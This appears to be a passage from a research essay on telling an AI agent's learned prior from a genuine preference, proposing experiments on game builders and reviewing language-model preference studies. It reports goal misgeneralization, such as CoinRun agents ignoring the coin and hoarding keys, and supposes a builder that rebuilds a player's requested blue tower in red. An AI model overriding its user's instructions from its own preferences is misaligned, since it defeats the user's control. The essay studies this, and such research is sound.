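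Now suppose a builder likes familiar completions for their own sake, so that u(g) = ln p(g). The product becomes p^(1+β), and β = 2 again gives an exponent of 3. In every scene, this liking is mathematically the same as a sharpened prior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar overlap in a test of 20 language models, which tended to choose tasks whose ideal answers matched their own free writing. The builder's liking would change whenever the speaker's likely meaning changed, so it belongs with the learned prior.

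### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Researchers can get more than one count by varying the commands and scenes. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even someone who knew what an agent would do in every situation couldn't infer its preferences without further assumptions.

They were concerned with people, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward, which stands for what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Any reward at all can fit the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A builder that favours red could be any of these:

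- An agent that wants nothing, with a planner that produces this behaviour regardless.
- An agent that wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it does, with a planner that picks the best immediate action.
- An agent that wants to avoid exactly what it does, with a planner that always picks the worst immediate action.

A sensible explanation of a builder's behavior also has an opposite that fits equally well. A builder that likes red and plans well behaves exactly like one that dislikes red and chooses the actions that worst satisfy its preferences.

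Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. All three odd explanations are close to the minimum length, because a few extra instructions convert any explanation that fits the behaviour into any of them. The mirror image is about as short as the original.

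They argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer because it has to specify which choices are mistakes. For example, in experiments, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences has to specify how much of each price came from this bias.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists divide the world into laws and starting conditions, and they could also "explain" everything with a single law that lists whatever happens, yet the search for simple laws has worked well. The odd explanations of a builder also have to include its policy, so if the shortest program for that policy works by ranking colours, a search for short programs should find the ranking first. This answers the informal part of the argument well, but it assumes that the builder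 ranks colours, which is the point in dispute. It also does little about the mirror image.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add assumptions that observation alone can't supply, as people do when they judge each other's motives. For a builder, a modest assumption would be that an agent skilled at carrying out orders is also skilled at getting what it wants. Nebula used the right colour throughout a test in which the instructions named one. If it built in red when no colour was named, this assumption would rule out the possibility that it was trying to build in blue and failing.

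Researchers can also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. She bets that she will win. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one better hand. Her bet fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would show whether she used the cards or Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of her reasoning stand for, and the same is true of a network's internal activity. Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would also help, given ordinary assumptions about how people plan.

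### Defaults as predictions of what people do

Some researchers would set u to zero and treat every default as a guess about people. This suits an agent that has only imitated recordings, since its training rewarded only accurate prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers whether the idea also holds after reinforcement learning. On this reading, a policy trained with a KL penalty still predicts what somebody would do, but given that the attempt scores well.

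A model can give the same default almost every time and still have a wider prior. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for several states with probabilities, the averaged answers closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. The model would have seemed to strongly prefer California if they had only counted single answers.

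This view is harder to defend for agents whose rewards pull them away from anything people did. The KL result describes an ideal policy, and Mittal and colleagues note that developers often leave out the KL penalty. They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with two different rewards. Its best score on a set of maths problems was 45.5% when they rewarded answers to which it already gave high probability, and 51.5% when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding correct answers must therefore have done more than sharpen the model's existing predictions.

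Training on a reward may have added skill rather than a preference. For example, a reward that is the same for every colour can teach a builder to stack blocks without teaching it to favour red. The prediction view is therefore most plausible for details that the goal left open and the reward ignored, and least plausible for details that affected the score.

### Defaults as steering

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively.

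The case for this view is that wants describe real patterns in behavior. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss that many different movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, if a builder fetches red blocks from a chest, digs them up or trades for them, "it wants red" predicts all three better than a list of key presses does. It wouldn't matter whether the builder learned the pattern from recordings or from rewards. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

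An obvious objection is that this would attribute preferences to too many things, even a lectern, which could be said to want to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing a desire to the lectern predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He does treat thermostats as a very simple case of things with desires.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter condition, that talk of wants is justified only when the behaviour has nothing simpler in common than its goal. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule explains every case without a desire for food. By this standard, a builder that selects red whenever the command contains no colour word has only a habit, and so does CraftAssist when it applies a hand-written rule. A builder may have a preference if it ends up with red in many different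 ways.

Another problem is that an agent has to fill in open details even if it has no preference about them. Dennett describes a customer who asks for baked beans and is asked how many. Language can force people to state wants more precisely than they hold them. Similarly, a builder has to give a tower some colour, so its choice of red may be no more meaningful than the number of beans the customer picks.

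Language models are also harder to interpret in this way than people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that what they seem to believe changes easily with context, and that they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer could also explain a pure predictor as wanting to do what people would do. The prediction view and the intentional stance could then match on every tower and differ only over the word "want". A preference that doesn't depend on the speaker has to be more than wanting to do what people would do.

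### Preferences that depend on the scene

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of human values. CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and these become what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence that is active in similar situations.

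For a game agent, this amounts to replacing u(g) with u(g, o), a ranking that varies with the scene. An agent that was often rewarded in training for gathering wood in forests may tend to gather wood when it sees trees, but not when it is on a beach. Such an agent would have real preferences even though it didn't apply one ranking everywhere.

There is some support for this in language models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts and influences which task they choose. When a model was given an evil persona, this measure shifted along with its choices. This shows that a preference-like quantity can depend on context, but it doesn't show that separate rewards built up that quantity in the way shard theory describes.

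*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models' rankings stayed relatively stable while the strength of their preferences varied, and that this instability showed only when the options were nearly equal. A builder's options for an open detail such as colour are probably often nearly equal, so its share of red towers could vary from scene to scene even if it always ranked red above blue.

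The main weakness of the scene-dependent view is its flexibility. If u can take a new value in every scene, the view can fit any set of counts, so it is testable only when it predicts in advance which scenes will activate a preference. It also explains less about an agent that has only imitated recordings, because that agent was never rewarded for gathering wood.

### What each view predicts for open details

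Suppose the speakers' habits in the red and blue example reverse, so that people who name no colour now mean blue 40% of the time and red 30%, and the builder knows this. If the builder sharpens the prior with an exponent of 3, red's share of the red and blue towers falls from 71% to 29%. If it instead has a fixed preference of 0.59 for red, that share falls only to 57%, because the builder's odds of red are still 1.8 times the speakers'. The table makes the same comparison for other changes.

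| Change | Only predictions | Steady preference for red | Preference that depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers start to mean blue more often | The builder mostly switches to blue | It keeps the same extra lean towards red | It keeps the lean only in some scenes |
| Red blocks are farther away | It walks as far for red as it expects people to want | It walks farther than that | It makes the extra effort only in some scenes |
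| The usual way to get red stops working | It does what people would do in that position | It looks for another way to get red | It looks for another way only in some scenes |
| The scene is unlike any in training | Its choice follows the closest human habit it has learned | The lean towards red remains | The lean may disappear or change colour |

Researchers can easily miss the last column if they combine their counts. Suppose the builder has an excess of 0.59 in villages and none in forests, and builds equally often in both. Across both settings, its towers would be 50% red and 27.5% blue, an excess of 0.31, which looks like a weak preference for red everywhere.

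## Experiments that could tell a prior from a preference

Suppose a builder uses red for 71% of its red and blue towers when the command names no colour, although speakers who leave out the colour mean red only 57% of the time. Three explanations fit this count. The builder may have a fixed habit of using red, whoever is speaking. It may have no preference for red but sharpen its guess about what the speaker means by cubing the odds. Or it may guess the speaker's meaning correctly but also have a preference that multiplies the odds of red by 1.8. Five experimental designs could help separate these explanations, and researchers have run experiments similar to several of them on other systems.

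### 1. Tell the builder about the speaker

Researchers could tell the builder that this player always builds in blue, give it the instruction "build a tower", and record the colours it uses. A builder with a fixed habit of using red would still use red. A builder with a prior and a builder with a preference would both switch to blue, because this kind of preference can't make a builder use a colour that the speaker certainly doesn't want. To tell those two apart, researchers need players whose wishes are less certain.

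Suppose the builder sees a list of the player's last 100 towers and takes the share of red ones as the chance that the player wants red now. For each list, the researchers collect 200 towers that are either red or blue. The table shows how many of the 200 should be red.

| Red towers on the player's list | Fixed habit | Sharpened guess | Preference for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 141 | 141 | 141 |
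| 80 of 100 | 141 | 197 | 176 |
| 50 of 100 | 141 | 100 | 129 |
| 30 of 100 | 141 | 15 | 87 |

The evenly split list is especially useful because sharpening has no effect on even odds. With 200 towers, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 14, so 100 and 129 are easy to tell apart. With 25 towers, the expected counts would be about 12 and 16, and chance could easily produce that gap.

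A greedy builder would use the same colour every time, so its counts would be 0 or 200. Researchers could instead vary red's share of the list and find where the builder switches to blue. It should switch when red falls below 50% if it has no preference, or below about 36% if it prefers red.

The main confound is a mistaken belief about speakers, which can produce the same choices as a preference. Suppose a builder has no preference but wrongly thinks that 71% of speakers want red. If it then gets a clue that is four times as likely to come from a speaker who wants blue, its odds of red fall from 2.4 to 0.6, so it uses red 38% of the time. A builder that likes red and has accurate beliefs would also go from 71% to 38%, because the clue divides its odds by four too.

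A long history of towers, half of them red, can separate the two builders. If the mistaken builder holds its belief as firmly as if it had already seen ten towers, its estimate falls to about 60% after ten such towers and to 52% after 100. The builder that likes red stays near 64% however long the history is.

Asking the builder what it expects the player to want may produce unreliable answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. They found that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' answers.

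A builder might also use blue because the word "blue" appears in its input. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a useful control. Language models read about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and about how people treated them. In one study, this information clearly revealed nothing about people's tastes. For example, people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which were worth less. Half of the sessions swapped the names, in case a model favoured one of them. A matching control for the builder would mention that somebody else's house is blue.

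Finally, a builder that ignores the list may be unable to use it. Researchers could check this by listing the heights of the player's towers and seeing whether the builder's own towers change height.

### 2. Make the default cost more

Here the researchers put red and blue blocks at equal distances from the builder, then move the red ones further away until it uses the two colours equally often. The number of extra steps at that point is a price for red. Suppose each extra step multiplies the odds of red by 0.9, whichever explanation is right. The builder should then switch at these distances:

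| Red towers on the player's list | Fixed habit | Sharpened guess | Preference for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 8 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 50 of 100 | 8 steps | 0 steps | 6 steps |
| 30 of 100 | 8 steps | −24 steps | −2 steps |

A negative number means the blue blocks would have to be further away. With 100 towers at each of seven distances, researchers could locate the switching point to within about two steps either way, which is enough to distinguish a switching point of 6 steps from one of 0.

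The top row shows that making a builder walk further for red does not by itself distinguish a prior from a preference. The builder may walk eight extra steps because it prefers red or because it thinks the player does. The test can separate these explanations if the researchers also control what the builder knows about the player. For example, the player could say, "I don't mind which colour, but be quick." A builder that cares only about the player's wishes would then have no reason to walk further for red.

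The builder may walk past blue blocks because it hasn't noticed them, so vision is a confound, as with FILM and red apples. Researchers can check this by asking for each colour by name at every distance. If the builder promptly fetches nearby blue blocks when told to, it can evidently find them.

Imitation is another confound. Players who walked a long way for red blocks in the recordings presumably wanted red, but a cloned builder may copy the long walk without wanting red. The blocks should therefore be arranged in ways that are rare in the recordings.

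### Price and choice tests on language models

The closest existing experiment to a price test is in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), which used three Anthropic language models that are now old. Each model controlled a character in a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. The letters in one room covered topics the model had said it would like to discuss. The letters in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively.

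Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In one, it could explore freely. In another, after reading four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room: 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average number of letters that two of the models read per session.

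| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, entry fees | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, entry rewards | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, entry fees | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, entry rewards | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read more about its favourite topics in every condition, though the difference nearly vanished when there were rewards. The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, barely favoured any topic when exploring freely and mostly chose the criticism room when it offered the highest reward.

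These prices are hard to interpret. The models could spend coins only on entry, and they never learned why they should save or collect them. One fee of 20 coins opened a room with 20 letters, so a model that stayed to read them all paid one coin per letter. The models often miscounted their coins, some sessions got stuck in loops, and ten sessions per condition is a small sample. The agreement between what a model said it liked and what it read is better evidence, but a model that had learned to portray a character with certain interests could show it too.

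Choice tests avoid the problem of worthless coins by asking a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to fit the choices:

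P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability using the bell curve. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

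Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also find that larger models have more similar values, and suspect shared training text is the reason. A learned prior could also explain these results, since a model that predicts the choices of one consistent kind of person would make consistent choices too. The questions are about what the model would prefer, and don't include a speaker whose wishes the researchers can vary.

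In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate a model to work harder. The values they fitted for seven models predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared the texts written for the two outcomes.

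The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could write better text and the judges could recognize it, because text written after simply urging a model to do well won 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome to success lowered the win rate to 40.5% against text written from a prompt with no outcome.

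This is strong evidence that the fitted values don't work as incentives for writing. It is less informative about a builder's colour choice, because a preference could decide between two equally easy actions without making an agent try harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction. In that study, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

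In games, too, results from questions may not carry over to actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict models' final-round choices from their answers to earlier questions. Because the choices came from the final round, differences in planning ahead couldn't explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from the choices, most consistently in how much money the model won for itself.

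*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a check that would suit many of these tests. Before the experiment, researchers show its text to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If the predictions are right, the result can't distinguish an internal state from an ordinary continuation of the text. The paper tries this on a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about traumatic events and less anxious after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. None of the 43 published studies audited in the paper had ruled out ordinary text continuation as an explanation.

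### 3. Change the means but keep the outcome

Suppose red blocks have always been in the left-hand chest and blue ones in the right. Researchers swap the contents in plain view and ask for a tower without naming a colour. A builder that has only learned to go left will now build in blue, while one that is aiming for a red tower will go right.

Psychologists use related tests to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes changing either the link between an action and its outcome or the value of the outcome. Swapping the chests changes the link, while outcome devaluation, the best-known animal test, changes the value.

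*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical procedure:

1. Rats learn two actions that produce different foods, grain pellets and sucrose pellets.
2. For one hour, each rat has free access to 15 grams of one of these foods, so that it becomes less appealing.
3. For ten minutes, the rat can perform either action, but neither produces any food.
4. The rat then gets both foods, and the researchers measure how much it eats of each to confirm that the devaluation worked.

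A goal-directed rat should perform the action for the devalued food less often, while a habitual rat should keep performing it as often as before. The test provides no food because the rat could otherwise learn from the now unappealing pellets as it goes.

Results can depend on how much training came first. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises studies in which animals adjusted after moderate training but not after extensive training. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many others in which actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Habits are also hard to create in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, including one in which participants learned to avoid electric shocks and the researchers then disconnected one of the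 electrodes. It would be sensible to test copies of a builder saved at several stages of training.

The chest test can show whether the builder aims for red, but not whether it prefers red itself or thinks the player wants it, since it would go to the right-hand chest in both cases. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the evenly split list from design 1. If the builder still seeks out red more often than blue, even when it has to dig up red or trade for it, a preference becomes more plausible than a habit or a guess about the player.

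Lack of skill is one confound. A builder that can't dig will use blue whatever it prefers, so the researchers should first confirm that it can obtain red when told to. Another confound is learning during the test. An agent that remembers recent events may discover the new arrangement by trial and error, so its first attempt is the most informative.

True devaluation is harder to arrange because nobody knows what, if anything, makes red valuable to a builder. An experimenter could let the builder discover, in a session without towers, that red blocks now crumble soon after someone places them. If it still used red when asked for a tower, it would be acting out of habit. Stopping would be harder to interpret, because the builder might be avoiding red only because players don't want crumbling towers.

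### Two goals that coincided in training

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and continued skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage.

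How often such an agent gets the coin is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A simple program that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and traps, so its success rate doesn't show that it was trying to get the coin.

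"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also led to the same behavior in training. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by making the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to the estimate. Predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

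It is debatable whether "go right" is a goal or merely a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how likely an agent's path is if the agent is seeking some goal with how likely it is if the agent follows an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. But the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, and its result depends on which goals and policies the researchers consider.

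Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The CoinRun agents received no instructions, so they had no speaker whose intent they could infer. The experiment shows how to separate two goals that were equivalent during training, and a researcher would need to do the same with "build what the player wants" and "build in red". It doesn't show that agents trained to follow instructions acquire goals like "build in red".

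### 4. Retrain with the colours swapped

Researchers could also train a new builder on recordings with red and blue swapped, so that people who name no colour mean blue 40% of the time and red 30%. If the old builder's default was a learned prior, the new builder should favour blue.

However, a preference acquired in training could change in the same way. If the old builder came to like red because red towers were common or earned more reward, the new one would come to like blue for the same reason. A default that follows the training data therefore reveals its source, but not whether it is a prior or a preference. The test is more informative if the default doesn't change, because it must then come from somewhere else, such as the pretrained model or the vision system.

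Changing one source at a time can help researchers trace the default. If they swap the colours in the recordings but leave the reward program alone, the share of red towers should fall much further if the default came from training that amplified a pattern in the recordings than if it came from a small accidental reward for red towers. A default that came from rewards might still be a belief about what speakers want, so the researchers would still need to run design 1.

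Chance in training is another confound. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this apparent preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

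The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of random events in training. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This happened because a computer screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking for either colour, and which one it learns is arbitrary. An apparent preference for a shape could therefore come from a habit of looking for green.

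The experiments also needed a baseline for accidents. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

A single retrained builder proves little because its default may depend on its random seed, and even thousands of towers from that builder can't show how much. Researchers would need to train perhaps 20 builders on each version of the data, each with a different seed, and compare the builders' averages.

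Schulz and Scheuber suggest also testing a "told copy", which is the original builder with the swapped habits described in its input instead of learned through retraining. If the told copy favours blue as much as the retrained builders do, knowledge about players alone could explain the retraining result. If it doesn't, and it can use similar descriptions on another task, then retraining produced something that the description couldn't, which might be a preference or a habit.

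### 5. Overrule the default, then wait

In the last design, a player tells the builder to make a blue tower. After the builder finishes, the player gives no further commands, and the researchers watch what it does with the red and blue blocks nearby.

After building the blue tower the player asked for, a builder that only tries to satisfy the player should leave it alone. A builder that prefers red may rebuild it in red once the command no longer constrains it. To rule out a general habit of remodelling, the researchers should run an equal number of sessions in which the player asks for red. If the builder turns 30 of 200 blue towers red but only 5 of 200 red towers blue, it has a preference for red that the command had suppressed.

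The player could instead ask for "another tower". Going back to red would then be weaker evidence of a preference, because one request for blue reveals only a little about what the player wants next, and a builder that expects most people to want red might reasonably return to it.

Imitation is a serious confound here, as it was for the first SIMA's no-language agent, because people often keep playing after they finish a task. The builder might also return to red because the original command has dropped out of its recent history. Conversely, an agent like SIMA 2, which learned to stand still after a task, might do nothing even if it had a preference. Researchers could test copies from before and after that training.

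Some CoinRun behaviour offers a loose parallel. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent that has passed the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. An agent pursuing the coin would have turned back. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had evidently learned to pursue keys even when it had no use for them.

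### Looking inside the agent

All five designs infer the cause of a default from behaviour, whereas activation patching intervenes in the network itself. Researchers run a model with the normal instruction, saving its internal activity, and then with an altered instruction. They repeat the altered run with the saved activity inserted at one layer. If this changes the output, that layer carries information that affects what the model does.

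In October 2026, Wulff applied this method to two robot policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. Wulff replaced words in the instructions with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions, named an object that wasn't there, or removed the instruction entirely. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, so whether the object was present apparently had little influence on the model's output.

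Patching every layer is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with a faster method based on gradients. The correlation between the estimates and the exact results was 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. A study of π0.5 that relied on the faster method alone could easily have picked out the wrong layers.

Wulff compared the policies' predicted movements with the original demonstrations but didn't have the robots carry out those movements. The experiment therefore shows that the words influence the predicted movements, but not that the robots interpret the words correctly. It also didn't test for preferences.

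Researchers could test a builder by combining patching with design 1. They would show it one list of mostly red towers and another of mostly blue ones, then look for a layer where swapping the activity also swaps the colour the builder chooses. If they found one, they could insert the activity produced by an evenly split list at that layer in every session. If the builder still leaned towards red, that would suggest the lean comes from something other than its beliefs about the player. However, those beliefs could still cause the lean if they also affect other parts of the network.

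None of these experiments tested SIMA, an IGLU builder or an ALFRED agent. Nebula would be practical for trying designs 1 and 4 first, because the conversation it reads could include a player's earlier requests. It is unsuitable for the test that varies walking distance, since it never has to walk. ALFRED agents do walk, so researchers could run that test on them with mugs of different colours.
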